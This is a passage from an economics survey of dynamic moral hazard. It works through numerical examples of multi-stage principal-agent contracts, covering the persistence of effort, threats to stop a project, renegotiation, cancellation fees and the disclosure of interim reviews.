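To make the agent work in the second period, the principal needs a gap of 1/0.3 = 3.33 units of utility between success and failure. This gap also deters him from idling in the first period. If he idled then and worked later, he would lower his chance of a second-period success by 0.4 and lose 1.33, which is more than the 1 he would save in effort. If he idled in both periods, he would lose 2.33 and save 2. So he works from the start even if the principal ignores the first result. She pays him 30.25 in the first period whatever the result, and then 34.03 for a second-period success or 17.36 for a failure. The risk premium is 0.444. If first-period effort had no lasting effect, she would also have to reward a first-period success, which would add 0.08.

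Mukoyama and Şahin prove when the principal should ignore the first result completely. Let p₁₀ be the chance of a second-period success for an agent who worked in the first period and idled in the second, define p₁₁, p₀₁ and p₀₀ in the same way, and let δ be the discount factor. The agent's pay is independent of the first result if and only if

δ(p₁₁ − p₀₁) ≥ p₁₁ − p₁₀ and δ(p₁₀ − p₀₀) ≥ p₁₁ − p₁₀.

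Idleness in the first period must therefore hurt the second result at least as much as idleness in the second period does, even after discounting. When the lasting effect of first-period effort is weaker, the first result still affects pay, but less. If first-period effort added only 0.2 to the chance of a second-period success, whatever the agent did later, then a first-period success would need to be worth only 0.67 to him instead of 2.

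The principal ignores the first result, even though it is informative about first-period effort. This doesn't violate the informativeness principle, though it seems to, because the second-period gap already gives the agent more than enough reason to work in the first period. Only the incentive constraints for second-period effort bind, and the first result is uninformative about that effort, so basing pay on it would only add risk.

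How strong the lasting effect of effort must be for pay not to depend on the first result varies with the job. In one of Mukoyama and Şahin's examples, effort builds human capital, and pay is independent of the first result only if that capital does not depreciate. In another, a worker divides a fixed amount of effort between training and production, and his pay can be independent of the first result even with some depreciation. In a three-period version with strong lasting effects, the principal ignores the first two results and pays the same wage in the first two periods.

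Mukoyama and Şahin apply that version to unemployment insurance, where the hidden effort is job search. In models where search has no lasting effect, the best benefits fall steadily during unemployment, to keep people searching. If early search also improves later chances of finding a job, it can be best to keep benefits nearly constant and then cut them sharply. American benefits roughly follow this pattern, since they stay constant until they run out. The result depends on how strongly early search affects later chances, and the example assumes the strength of that effect.

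Lasting effects also make commitment more valuable. In the numerical example, an agent who was free to leave after the first period would idle, collect a utility of 11 and then take the outside job for another 10, which is more than the 20 he gets in total from the contract. The flat first wage works only if he must stay for the second period, when he bears the consequences of idling. Short contracts face a further problem, because only the agent knows his second-period chances when a new one is signed. Salanie and Rey (1996), in *On the Value of Commitment with Asymmetric Information*, point out that the earlier results on short contracts exclude hidden actions with this effect.

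### What later results reveal

Hopenhayn and Jarque (2007), in *Moral Hazard and Persistence*, isolate the effect of later information by letting the agent act only once. His effort at the start affects the results of every later period, and he consumes his wage each period. The principal can treat the whole sequence of results as one outcome, so this is a one-stage problem with more informative results. The agent's pay at any date depends on how much more likely the results so far are with effort than without.

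Suppose a single effort, costing 1, raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8 in both of two periods. With the same utility function and outside option as before, the cheapest contract is:

| Results so far | Probability with effort | Probability without effort | Ratio | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 0.64 | 0.09 | 7.11 | 28.20 |
| One success, in the first period | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 28.02 |
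| One success and one failure | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 27.33 |
| One failure, in the first period | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 25.75 |
| Two failures | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 19.90 |

Wages follow the ratio regardless of when the principal pays them. Two failures are strong evidence that the agent made no effort, and an agent who did make an effort rarely fails twice, so punishing two failures severely adds little risk. An agent who idled would lose 0.22 units of utility in the first period and 0.78 in the second. The total risk premium is 0.035. If his effort affected only the first result, the premium would be 0.08, even if the principal spread the reward over both periods.

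Hopenhayn and Jarque show that, when results are independent from period to period, inducing effort costs the principal less the longer its effects last and the stronger they are. If the effects never fade and the principal can punish without limit, the cost approaches the first best as the number of periods grows, because she can wait until she can tell almost perfectly from the results whether the agent worked.

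Later pay is also riskier after an early failure than after an early success. In the example, the agent's second wage is 28.20 or 27.33 after a success, and 27.33 or 19.90 after a failure. *Unobservable Persistent Productivity and Long Term Contracts* (Hopenhayn and Jarque, 2009) derives this pattern for square-root utility and contrasts it with repeated effort, where uncertainty about future utility does not depend on past results. For instance, in the two-period contract that splits the reward, the second-period gap is 2 units of utility after either first result.

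Hopenhayn and Jarque summarise a 2005 result by Jarque, who returned to an agent who works in every period and found a case in which the lasting effects of effort leave the pattern of pay unchanged. The agent chooses from a continuous range of efforts, his disutility is proportional to effort, and the chance of success depends on an accumulated stock of past effort. Suppose a fraction ρ of the stock survives each period. An extra unit of stock takes one unit of effort today but saves ρ units tomorrow, which are worth δρ units today, so the net effort is 1 − δρ. The principal can therefore solve an ordinary problem without lasting effects, in which the agent chooses the stock directly and each unit takes only this net effort.

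In Jarque's model, an agent who idles today will find it worthwhile to make up the missing stock of effort tomorrow, so tomorrow's result does not reveal that he idled. In Mukoyama and Şahin's model, the agent cannot catch up because he chooses only between effort and no effort. Whether later results can replace a reward for the intermediate outcome therefore depends on whether the agent can make up for an early lapse before anyone measures its effects.

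## When should the principal stop the project halfway, and can she commit to it?

The principal can't take money from an agent with limited liability, but she can deny him the chance to earn more by stopping the project after a poor first stage. She may also stop because the second stage is no longer expected to earn enough to cover its cost. Punishing the agent can mean stopping a project that is still worth finishing, and a principal who has threatened to do this will be tempted to change her mind.

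### Stopping as a punishment

Zhang and Fang illustrate termination with an employer who earns 10 if a worker completes a task. Early effort costs the worker 8 and leads to a good interim evaluation with probability 0.99. Without it the evaluation is certain to be bad. After a good evaluation the task succeeds without further effort. After a bad one, effort costing 4 gives it a 0.6 chance of success, and idleness a 0.1 chance. (The table in the paper attaches these chances to the wrong evaluations, but the text and the results use them as given here.)

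If the contract pays only for the final outcome, the employer cannot profitably induce early effort. A bonus for success also rewards a worker who idles at first and catches up later, so inducing early effort would take a bonus of at least 10.2, which is more than the task is worth. The employer does best with a bonus of 8. The worker then idles at first, gets a bad evaluation and works after it, and the employer earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

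If the principal instead commits to stopping after a bad evaluation, a worker who skips the early effort gets nothing. A bonus of 8.08 is then enough to make him work at the start, and she earns 1.9. (Zhang and Fang use a bonus of 8.2, which earns her about 1.8.) The total surplus falls from 2 to 1.9 because idling first and working later is the cheaper way to do the task. But the worker keeps none of the surplus as rent, whereas he kept 0.8 of it under the outcome-only contract.

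The student's teacher can use the same threat. If she promises 2 for a working program and stops the project after a failed review, the student prepares, and the teacher earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. This is more than the 2.53 she earns with the best outcome-only contract, but less than the 2.75 she earns with the milestone payment. She earns 0.05 less than with the milestone payment because stopping gives up the programs that would have worked by luck after a failed review, which are worth 0.1 × 0.1 × 5.

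In general, a fully contingent contract does at least as well as any termination contract if continuing costs the principal nothing and rewards are never negative. The principal can convert any termination contract into a fully contingent one by letting the project continue after every intermediate outcome, paying nothing where it would have stopped, and keeping all other payments the same. An unpaid agent does nothing and expects zero, as he did when the project ended there. Each intermediate outcome is therefore worth as much to him as before, so he has no reason to change his initial action. The principal's expected payment is also unchanged, and she collects whatever the unpaid agent happens to produce. For the employer, this adds 0.01, raising her profit to 1.91.

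### How much can termination add?

Zhang and Fang compare termination with outcome-only contracts, under which the principal cannot withhold pay because of a bad intermediate outcome. Being able to stop the project can raise her profit far above what these contracts yield. In the paper's extreme example with a costly start, each initial action leads to its own intermediate outcome. The principal can stop the project after every intermediate outcome except the one that follows the costly start, and a payment for final success that just covers the agent's cost then leaves her the entire surplus. The gain over the outcome-only profit is of order N₁N₂, the same as with a milestone payment. Termination adds nothing if each final outcome can follow only one intermediate outcome, because the principal can then pay zero for the final outcomes that follow a bad intermediate outcome.

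The two kinds of contract differ most when the first stage depends on luck alone. Milestone payments are useless in that case, but Zhang and Fang construct an example in which termination multiplies the profit from an outcome-only contract by a factor of order S × N₂. In their example, final outcomes that prove effort in some projects occur without effort in others.

For example, suppose luck makes a project promising or hopeless with equal probability. In a promising project, effort costs 2 and leads to a success worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to a worthless by-product with probability 0.1. An idle agent succeeds with probability 0.4 and never gets the by-product. A hopeless project always ends in the by-product. To motivate effort, the principal would like to pay 20 for the by-product, which costs her 2 on average in a promising project and leaves the agent no rent. But under an outcome-only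 contract, she would also pay 20 for every hopeless project. The most she can earn with such a contract is 2, either by paying 5 for success or by paying nothing. If she can stop hopeless projects, she can offer 20 for the by-product and earn 3, the full surplus.

However, stopping makes up for a restriction on pay. If the principal can make pay fully contingent, she can earn the same 3 without stopping any project, by paying 20 for the by-product only in promising ones.

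An additive contract can also beat every termination contract, as Zhang and Fang prove with their example of two free routes. Route A leads to an easy finish with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a dead end. Route B is equally likely to lead to an easy finish or a hard one that requires effort costing 1. Suppose success is worth 20 to the principal. She earns 18.6 from an additive contract that induces route B and the later effort. To induce route B by termination, she would have to stop the project whenever the finish turned out to be easy, so she would lose half of her successes and earn only 9.5. The best termination contract lets the agent take route A and earns her 18.

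### When it costs something to continue

The principal has a separate reason to stop when the second stage uses up her money or time. Suppose supervising the student after the review costs the teacher *k*. After a pass, the program is certain to work, so she continues for any *k* below 5. After a fail, a student who expects no pay produces 0.5 on average, so she stops if *k* is above 0.5.

If the principal could observe effort, she would continue after a fail as long as *k* was below 2, the surplus from having the student work. She stops at a lower *k* because inducing this effort would raise the student's rent by more than it adds to the surplus.

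Ohlendorf and Schmitz include such a cost in their model of two technically unrelated periods, in which the agent can vary his effort. Their second proposition gives the best policy for a principal who can commit:

| Continuation cost *k* | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a first cut-off | Continue | Continue |
| Between the first and second cut-offs | Continue with some probability | Continue |
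| Between the second and third cut-offs | Stop | Continue |
| Above the third cut-off | Stop | Continue with some probability |

The second cut-off lies below the highest one-period profit, so at some costs she commits to stop even though continuing would earn her money. Stopping makes failure worse for the agent, so early effort is cheaper to induce. The third cut-off lies above the one-period profit. At costs between the two, continuing after a success loses her money but is still a cheap way to reward the agent.

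The principal may continue with only some probability, because a small rent induces little effort. Suppose c(e) = e²/2, R = 1 and k = 0.12, and she wants to leave the agent a rent of 0.005. If she continued for certain, he would choose an effort of 0.1 and she would lose 0.03. If she instead continues with probability 0.17 and offers a bonus of 0.24, his expected rent is still 0.005 and she gains 0.011. But Ohlendorf and Schmitz show that with a quadratic cost of effort, the best two-period contract never randomizes in this way. The first two cut-offs then coincide, and their formulas put the cut-off at about 0.126 in this example. Before subtracting k, the best one-period profit is 0.25 and the first-best surplus is 0.5, so a principal who can commit stops after a failure at values of k well below those at which the second period would no longer be worthwhile.

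### Will she carry out the threat?

So far the principal has kept to her contract. Now suppose she and the agent can replace it halfway if both agree. In the student's project with no continuation cost, the best contract pays 2 for a pass, and a student who fails the review gives up. He and the teacher would then both gain from switching to the one-stage bonus of 2.857, so they will agree to it.

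A student who foresees this has less to fear from failing, so the teacher has to promise him more for a pass, and her profit falls from 2.75 to 2.614. If she writes the new terms into the original contract, it becomes renegotiation-proof, meaning that the two parties would never both want to change it halfway. She can do this with any contract they would otherwise renegotiate, so she loses nothing by considering only renegotiation-proof ones. In Ohlendorf and Schmitz's model, this is true no matter who makes the new offer or how the parties share the gain.

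Their third proposition describes the result. If the best one-period profit exceeds the continuation cost, the project always continues, and

first best ≥ effort after a success > first-period effort > effort after a failure = one-period effort.

The principal can no longer punish a failure by cutting the second-period bonus below its one-period level, because both parties would agree to restore the bonus. She can still reward a success by promising a generous second-period bonus. She would like to cut that bonus after the success, but the agent has no reason to agree.

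With c(e) = e²/2, R = 1 and no continuation cost, the contracts compare as follows:

| | With commitment | Renegotiation-proof |
|---|---|---|
| First-period effort | 0.634 | 0.563 |
| Effort after a success | 1 | 1 |
| Effort after a failure | 0.268 | 0.5 |
| Surplus | 0.835 | 0.850 |
| Agent's rent | 0.237 | 0.283 |
| Principal's profit | 0.598 | 0.566 |

The principal loses 0.032, but the agent gains more. Total surplus rises because the extra effort after a failure is worth more than the effort lost in the first period. The ability to commit benefits the principal here partly because it lets her waste some surplus to keep the agent's rent down.

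If the continuation cost is at least as high as the best one-period profit, the threat to stop is credible. The principal would lose money by continuing after a failure, and an agent without money cannot compensate her. The best contract with commitment is then already renegotiation-proof. In the example, the decision after a failure depends on the cost like this:

| Continuation cost | Effort observable | Effort hidden, with commitment | Effort hidden, without commitment |
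|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.126 | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| 0.126 to 0.25 | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Continue | Stop | Stop |

### Projects that are too good to fund

The principal can be better off with a higher cost, because it makes her threat to stop the project credible. If supervising the student costs the teacher 1.7, she gains 0.014 by continuing after a failed review. She therefore continues, as the student expects, and her profit from the whole project is only 0.914. If supervision costs 1.8, she would lose by continuing, so the student knows that a failed review ends the project, and the teacher's profit is 1.08.

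Ohlendorf and Schmitz show that the principal's profit jumps up in this way whenever the continuation cost reaches the best one-period profit. When R = 1, the jump occurs at a continuation cost of 0.25 and raises her profit from 0.316 to 0.391.

A lower return can have the same effect as a higher cost. Suppose the continuation cost is 0.12 and the principal chooses between two projects that differ only in R, the return from a success. Her best profit in a one-period contract is R²/4, which is 0.1225 when R is 0.70 and 0.1156 when R is 0.68. Only the first exceeds the continuation cost, so she would continue the better project after a failure and stop the worse one.

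| Return from each success | After a failure | First-period effort | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Continue | 0.381 | 0.147 |
| 0.68 | Stop | 0.396 | 0.157 |

The agent works harder on the worse project because he will get no second chance if he fails. If starting either project costs 0.15, the principal funds the worse one and rejects the better one, which is "too good" to be financed. This could not happen if she could commit, because she would threaten to stop the better project after a failure too, and would earn 0.170 from it before the starting cost. Without commitment, she would continue it after a failure to gain 0.0025, which lowers her payoff at the outset by 0.023.

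Ohlendorf and Schmitz give the same explanation for why an employer might reject an "overqualified" applicant, and they suggest it could also help explain why funders of development aid support inferior projects. In their model, everyone knows the quality of both projects from the start, whereas in the older theory of the soft budget constraint, a lender keeps refinancing bad projects because she did not know they were bad when she first lent. The effect occurs only if the one-period profit is close to the continuation cost. A much better project would still be more profitable, even though the principal could not credibly threaten to stop it.

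### Renegotiation with an agent who dislikes risk

When both parties are risk-neutral, they have something to renegotiate only if work remains. If the agent is risk-averse, they have a reason to renegotiate even in a one-stage job. Once he has chosen his effort, the risk in his pay no longer motivates him, so the principal could insure him and share the gain. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) lets the principal offer a new contract after the agent has chosen his effort but before its result.

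The agent in the one-period example has u(w) = 2√w. If the principal can commit to a contract, she pays him 32.49 for success and 22.09 for failure, and he works. But if she can't commit and is sure that he has worked, she would offer him a fixed wage of 30.25 instead and save the risk premium of 0.16. If he expected this offer, he would idle, because idling would give him a utility of 11 and working only 10. So he cannot be certain to work in equilibrium.

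Instead he randomises, and the principal offers him a menu. After choosing his effort, he can take a fixed wage of 25 or the risky pay of 32.49 and 22.09. He prefers the risky pay if he has worked. If he has idled, both options are worth 10 to him, and he takes the fixed wage.

The chance that he idled keeps her from offering more insurance. To make the risky pay safer without attracting an agent who had idled, she would have to raise the fixed wage too. For each unit of utility she adds to the fixed wage, an agent who idled costs her 5 more, while an agent who worked saves her 0.32 in risk premium. If he works with probability *x*, she leaves the menu alone only if 0.32*x* is at most 5(1 − *x*), so *x* can be at most 0.94. The 1988 working paper by Fudenberg and Tirole gives the general formula for this upper limit:

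x/(1 − x) = (p₁ − p₀)/(p₁(1 − p₁)) × m/(m₁ − m₀).

Here *m*, m₁ and m₀ are the inverse of marginal utility at the fixed wage, the wage for success and the wage for failure, respectively. As the agent's dislike of risk disappears, m₁ and m₀ approach each other and *x* approaches 1.

For many utility functions, the menu contains the same payments as a contract with commitment, and only the probability of effort changes. With the utility function used here, the principal can also raise *x* by paying the agent more than his outside option requires, because a richer agent needs less insurance. But one extra unit of utility raises *x* only from 0.940 to 0.945 and costs her between 5 and 6 in wages, so she would do it only if success were extremely valuable.

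Fudenberg and Tirole make it more plausible that an agent randomises exactly as the principal would like, by showing that he need not do so deliberately. Suppose agents differ slightly in how much they dislike effort, and only they know by how much. Those who dislike it more idle and the others work, which looks to the principal the same as one agent who randomises.

The result depends on who makes the new offer. Ma (1994) and Matthews (1995), as reported in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* (Wickelgren, 2003), found that the contract with commitment survives one round of renegotiation if the agent makes the offer. If the agent asks for insurance, the principal can refuse, suspecting that he has shirked.

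The principal can sometimes do without commitment even when the agent is risk-averse. In *Optimal Project Management*, the best contract is renegotiation-proof because promising the agent more lowers the principal's own value at every point in the project, so no change would benefit both. Her value equals the project's value minus the monetary value of the agent's promised utility, so when she stops depends only on the state of the project. She punishes poor results through the agent's pay and stops a project only because it is no longer worth continuing. She still stops at a point where she would have continued if she could observe effort, since the risk premium makes further work more expensive.

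### When the principal finds something better to do

The principal can also have the opposite problem of wanting to promise that she will not stop. In 2011 Nottingham's public authority replaced the consortium that had built and run its first tram line because it wanted another consortium to run and extend the network. It compensated the original consortium. Bozzoli and Pommey (2026), in *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard*, use this example of a principal who finds a better opportunity after the agent has done his work. In their model, the agent first chooses his effort. The principal then privately learns the value of an outside option, which she can take only by cancelling the project before its result is known. Both parties are risk-neutral, and the agent has limited liability.

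If the agent expects her to cancel often, his bonus must be larger to make up for the times when he will not collect it. With φ the chance that she continues, the necessary bonus is 1/φ times the one-stage bonus. But a larger bonus makes continuing less attractive to her, which raises the risk of cancellation further. To break this circle, she can promise the agent a fee if she cancels. She continues when

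outside option − fee ≤ value of the project − expected pay.

Continuing is efficient whenever the outside option is worth less than the project, because the agent's effort is already spent. If a court could verify the outside option, the principal would write this rule into the contract and promise no fee. But only she sees the outside option, and she would misreport its value whenever that saved her money, so the fee cannot depend on it.

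Three kinds of contract can be optimal for her: one that never lets her cancel, one that lets her cancel for a fee, and an at-will contract, which lets her cancel for free. Suppose that the outside option has an exponential distribution with mean 10, and that effort costs the agent 8.1 and is virtually indispensable for success. The formulas of Bozzoli and Pommey then give:

| Expected value of the project | Efficient chance of continuing | Chance she chooses | Cancellation fee |
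|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.865 | 0.900 | 12.0 |
| 28 | 0.939 | 0.900 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0 |

The fee is highest for the least valuable project because a valuable project already gives the principal enough reason to continue. She continues the least valuable project too often and the others not often enough. If effort cost 10 or more, a contract that still induced effort would never let her cancel.

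The fee also gives the agent a rent, although the principal has the private information. For the project worth 20, his expected bonus covers the cost of his effort, and the one-in-ten chance of receiving the fee adds 1.2.

Bozzoli and Pommey use the model to argue for a legal minimum fee. For the project worth 40, a minimum of 8.25 would make her decision efficient. She would pay the agent the same amount on average if she continued, so his pay no longer influences her choice. At-will contracts always lead to too many cancellations in the model, which is a reason for employment law to ban them even if workers are risk-neutral. A minimum fee has no effect on the project worth 20, because she already promises more than the law would require.

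The argument assumes that the principal cannot renegotiate the fee she uses to bind herself. Bozzoli and Pommey cite earlier work by Rogerson and Tirole in which renegotiation can weaken such fees.

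## Who should see the intermediate outcome?

In most of the models so far, both parties see the intermediate outcome. In practice, one party often has to look for it and then decide whether to tell the other.

Telling the agent the first-stage result can leave the principal worse off, even if the review that reveals it is free. An agent who does not know the result will work in the second stage if effort is worthwhile on average across the possible results, but one who knows it will work only if effort is worthwhile after that particular result. To get him to work in every case, the principal must then satisfy one incentive constraint after a good result and another after a bad one. Any contract that satisfies both also satisfies the average constraint, but the reverse is not true. Telling him the result therefore rules out some contracts that would have worked if he had not known it.

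A review can still be worthwhile for the principal because it may give her a new result to base pay on, and it lets her ask for effort only where it is worth its cost.

### Feedback when the stages are independent

In the model of Lizzeri and colleagues, the agent works for two periods. His effort in each period equals his probability of success in that period, and the first result has no effect on the second period. The principal sees both results and can base pay on them at the end, so she only has to decide whether to tell the agent the first result before the second period.

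Suppose first that she cannot change the pay. The agent gets 0.2 for one success and 0.8 for two, and an effort of *e* costs him e²/2. Their formulas then give:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First-period effort | 0.333 | 0.360 |
| Second-period effort after a success | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Second-period effort after a failure | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Expected number of successes | 0.667 | 0.704 |
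| Expected pay | 0.178 | 0.227 |

A success in the second period adds 0.6 to the agent's pay if he has already succeeded once, but only 0.2 if he has not. With feedback he can work harder in the first case than in the second. This makes an early success more valuable to him, so he also works harder in the first period. Lizzeri and colleagues show that feedback raises total effort under a wide range of fixed pay schemes. But it also raises the wage bill. If each success is worth 1 to the principal, her profit falls from 0.489 to 0.477. A division manager who is rewarded for output and has no say over the agent's pay would still give the feedback.

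When the principal can choose the pay as well, any given amount of expected effort costs her less if she says nothing. Her best contract without feedback pays only for two successes. Suppose effort costs e³/3 and she wants one success on average. She can promise 0.5 for two successes, and the agent then chooses an effort of 0.5 in each period. Her expected payment is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the agent learned that he had failed in the first period, he would stop working under this contract, so with feedback she must also pay for a single success. The cheapest contract then costs her about 0.202. (It has the agent work harder after a success than after a failure, as in Ohlendorf and Schmitz's model.)

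This argument against telling the agent how well he has done does not apply to information that helps him direct his effort. In an extension, the principal also learns halfway how valuable the agent's effort is to her. Lizzeri and colleagues show that she should tell him this and set his reward accordingly, while still hiding whether he succeeded.

In *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025) study a longer job with an all-or-nothing measure of performance. The best contract begins with a phase in which the agent gets no feedback and ends with full transparency. Hiding the agent's progress gets more effort out of him, but it also makes him more expensive to motivate, since he may be working towards a target he has already met.

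A cap on pay can reverse the case against a review, because the principal can then use second-stage rents as rewards for the first stage. In *Midterm Review*, where the stages are also independent, a review can get the agent to work when no contract based on the final result alone would. A later review gives better evidence of effort but leaves less future work to use as a reward. A review right at the start is strictly harmful, because it reveals almost nothing and the cap keeps the principal from attaching a huge reward to a weak signal. If the cap is tight, a review slightly before the end is always better than none.

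### A review that reveals new information

Chen and Chiu assume that nobody sees the first-stage result without a review, so a principal who skips the review can pay only for final success. The review therefore adds constraints and also lets her base pay on the first-stage result.

Take two projects that differ only in what happens after a bad first stage. In both, effort in the first stage costs the agent 0.1 and raises the chance of a good result from 0.3 to 0.7. Effort in the second stage costs him 1. The chances of final success are:

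| After the first stage | Without second-stage effort | With second-stage effort |
|---|---|---|
| Good result, either project | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bad result, fragile project | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Bad result, robust project | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Suppose the principal wants effort in both stages, whatever the first result. Without a review, second-stage effort raises the chance of success by 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34 on average, so she needs to offer a bonus of 1/0.34 = 2.94. This bonus is also enough to motivate first-stage effort. She expects to pay 1.91 for the fragile project, which succeeds with probability 0.65, and 2.09 for the robust one, which succeeds with probability 0.71.

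With a review that both parties see, the bonus must be 1/0.4 = 2.5 after a good result and 1/0.2 = 5 after a bad one. The bonus is larger after bad news because effort then makes less difference. Chen and Chiu compare this to low morale, since an agent who has lost confidence in the project needs a stronger incentive. For the fragile project, the expected payment is

0.7 × 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.85,

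slightly less than without the review.

The single bonus of 2.94 makes effort worth 1.18 to the agent after a good result and 0.59 after a bad one, although effort costs him 1 in both cases. With the review, the principal can make effort worth exactly 1 to him in each case, by providing less incentive after good results and more after bad ones. As in the one-stage problem, each unit of incentive costs her p₁/(p₁ − p₀), where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success without and with effort. This cost is 2 after a good result in both projects. After a bad result it is 1.5 in the fragile project, so the shift lowers her expected payment, but 2.5 in the robust one, where the shift raises her expected payment from 2.09 to 2.15.

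In the robust project, the agent would also rather fail the review, because a bonus of 2.5 after a good result gives him an expected net gain of 1, while a bonus of 5 after a bad result gives him 1.5. To make him work in the first stage, the principal has to make a good result worth 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 more to him than a bad one. She must therefore raise the bonus after a good result to 3.44, which brings her expected payment to 2.68.

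Chen and Chiu's Proposition 2 gives the general rule. Let g₀ and g₁ be the chances of final success after a good result, without and with effort, and b₀ and b₁ the chances after a bad result. The review can lower the cost of inducing effort throughout only if

b₁/b₀ > g₁/g₀,

that is, if effort raises the chance of success proportionally more after bad news than after good. Effort after bad news triples the chance in the fragile project, but multiplies it by only 1.67 in the robust one, compared with 2 after good news in both. The condition guarantees a saving only if first-stage effort is cheap enough. Otherwise the rent after a bad result again forces the principal to raise the reward for a good one. (The same comparison applies if the review is noisy, as long as the project can still succeed after a bad result.)

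### Giving up after bad news

The principal can also use the review to decide when to stop paying for effort. In the fragile project, effort after a bad result raises the overall chance of success by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and costs her 0.45 in expected pay. She stops paying for that effort if success is worth less than 0.45/0.06 = 7.5 to her. She then pays only the bonus of 2.5 after a good result, and her expected payment falls to 1.40.

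Effort after a bad result is efficient as soon as success is worth more than 1/0.2 = 5, so a principal who holds the review gives up too easily on projects worth between 5 and 7.5. If success is worth 6, for example:

| Fragile project | Surplus | Agent's rent | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, effort throughout | 2.80 | 0.81 | 1.99 |
| Review, effort throughout | 2.80 | 0.75 | 2.05 |
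| Review, no effort after a bad result | 2.74 | 0.60 | 2.14 |

The review is free and benefits the principal, but it lowers total surplus because she uses it to reduce the agent's rent.

For the robust project, the option to give up makes the review worthwhile again if success is worth less than about 11.5. If success is worth more, the principal does better without the review, because she wants effort after every intermediate result, and inducing it costs less when the agent does not know which result he has had.

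### When only the principal knows

Suppose the principal learns the first-stage result, keeps it from the agent, and can prove it to a court at the end. She can then base pay on the result without having to motivate the agent separately after good and bad results. Chen and Chiu show that if she wants effort in both stages, this never costs her more than a public review. For the robust project, she can promise 3.57 for final success after a good first stage and nothing otherwise. The agent, who does not know whether the first stage went well, works in both stages, and she expects to pay 2.00. In the fragile project, the expected payment falls to 1.83.

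This explains the apparent conflict with Lizzeri and colleagues' finding. They always let the principal base pay on a result she has not disclosed, whereas in Chen and Chiu's main model she has to disclose a result before she can use it in the contract.

The result of a review is often a judgement that no court can check. The principal may then want to misreport it, and an agent who expects this will ignore what she tells him. Suppose success in the robust project is worth 7. With a public review, she would offer the bonus of 2.5 after a good result and no bonus after a bad one, and expect 3.15. Now suppose she alone sees the result, and it is bad. If she admits it, the agent does nothing and she expects 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. If she announces a good result and he believes her, he works for the bonus and she expects 0.5 × (7 − 2.5) = 2.25, so she would lie.

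The principal can make her reports credible with an interim wage, a payment she owes the agent whenever she reports good news. A wage of 0.15 removes her gain from lying. Because the news is good 70% of the time, the wage costs her 0.105 on average. Her profit is then 3.05, compared with 2.88 without a review.

A larger bonus after good news would also deter the lie, but it would cost the principal more. An honest principal pays the bonus with probability 0.8, whereas one who lies about a bad result pays it with probability 0.5. Raising the bonus therefore costs her more when she is honest than when she lies, while a wage costs her the same in both cases. Chen and Chiu suggest that this may be why many procurement contracts pay as soon as the supplier passes a milestone, even though a deferred bonus works just as well in their model when the review is public.

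The principal is more tempted to lie when success is worth more, because she then loses more if the agent is discouraged. In the robust project, the necessary wage makes a private review unprofitable once success is worth more than about 7.8, compared with 11.5 for a public review.

If the principal wants effort after every result, her reason to lie is to save on pay. After a bad result in the fragile project, she owes the agent a bonus of 5. Announcing a good result instead would cut the bonus to 2.5 and save her 0.75 on average. To rule this out, she needs to pay an interim wage of 0.75, which raises her expected payment to 2.38, so she would do better to skip the review and pay 1.91. Chen and Chiu find that private reviews can lower the cost of inducing effort throughout, but only under restrictive conditions. They also cite a ten-year study of a social service department in which only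 three of a possible ten thousand ratings were below average.

### When only the agent knows

The agent usually has the closest view of his own work. Suppose he learns the first-stage result and the principal does not. A single bonus must then be 5 to keep him working after a bad result, and he collects it after a good one too. Asking him for the result does not help, because he would always report the bad one to get the larger bonus. The expected payment for effort throughout is now higher than under any of the other arrangements:

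| Who learns the first-stage result | Fragile project | Robust project |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.91 | 2.09 |
| Both | 1.85 | 2.68 |
| Principal, who can prove it at the end | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Principal, who reports it but cannot prove it | 2.38 | 3.03 |
| Agent | 3.25 | 3.55 |

A public review is therefore much more valuable if the agent would know the result anyway. But the principal may need his help to carry it out. If he can make the fragile project look bad by withholding documents, he will do so to get the bonus of 5, and preventing this again raises her expected payment to 3.25. If she plans to give up after a bad result, he has no reason to withhold documents, because a bad result then earns him nothing.

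The principal may also want to know the result so she can stop a failing project. The student's teacher, for example, could save the cost of supervising him after a failed review. Suppose only he learns the result, and she offers the outcome-only bonus of 2.22. After a fail he does nothing more, but he still has a one-in-ten chance of the bonus, which is worth 0.22 to him. He will keep quiet unless she pays him at least 0.22 for admitting that he failed. If the review were public, she could pay 2 for a pass and nothing for a fail, and he would earn no rent.

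Levitt and Snyder (1997) study such early warnings in general in *Is no news bad news?*. A risk-neutral agent with limited liability chooses between high and low effort and then privately learns *x*, the project's chance of success. High effort makes high values of *x* more likely. The agent reports *x* to the principal, who may cancel the project. The agent does no further work, so the principal's only problem is to induce both the early effort and an honest report.

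If the principal does nothing that affects the project's final outcome, she can get the agent to report the intermediate outcome honestly without paying him more. She pays a bonus for success that doesn't depend on his report, so he has no reason to lie. She can still use the report, for example by licensing another firm's technology when the agent expects his own project to fail. His project runs to its end, and its result measures his effort as well as before.

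If the principal cancels the project, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, so she cannot reward the agent for success. Suppose she cancels whenever the chance of success *x* is below a cutoff *z*, and pays a bonus *w* for success. An agent who hides bad news expects to earn *xw*. To make every agent below the cutoff report bad news, she must pay *zw* for a warning, which leaves an agent whose chance is exactly *z* indifferent between warning her and staying silent. The agent's pay for a warning therefore lies between *w*, his pay for success, and zero, his pay for a failure he did not warn of.

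The agent thus expects *w* times either *x* or *z*, whichever is larger. If effort costs *c*, he works only if

w × (average of max(x, z) with effort − average of max(x, z) without effort) ≥ c.

Paying the agent for warnings weakens his incentive to work, because an idle agent is more likely to have bad news to report. A higher cutoff narrows the gap in brackets, so the bonus has to rise.

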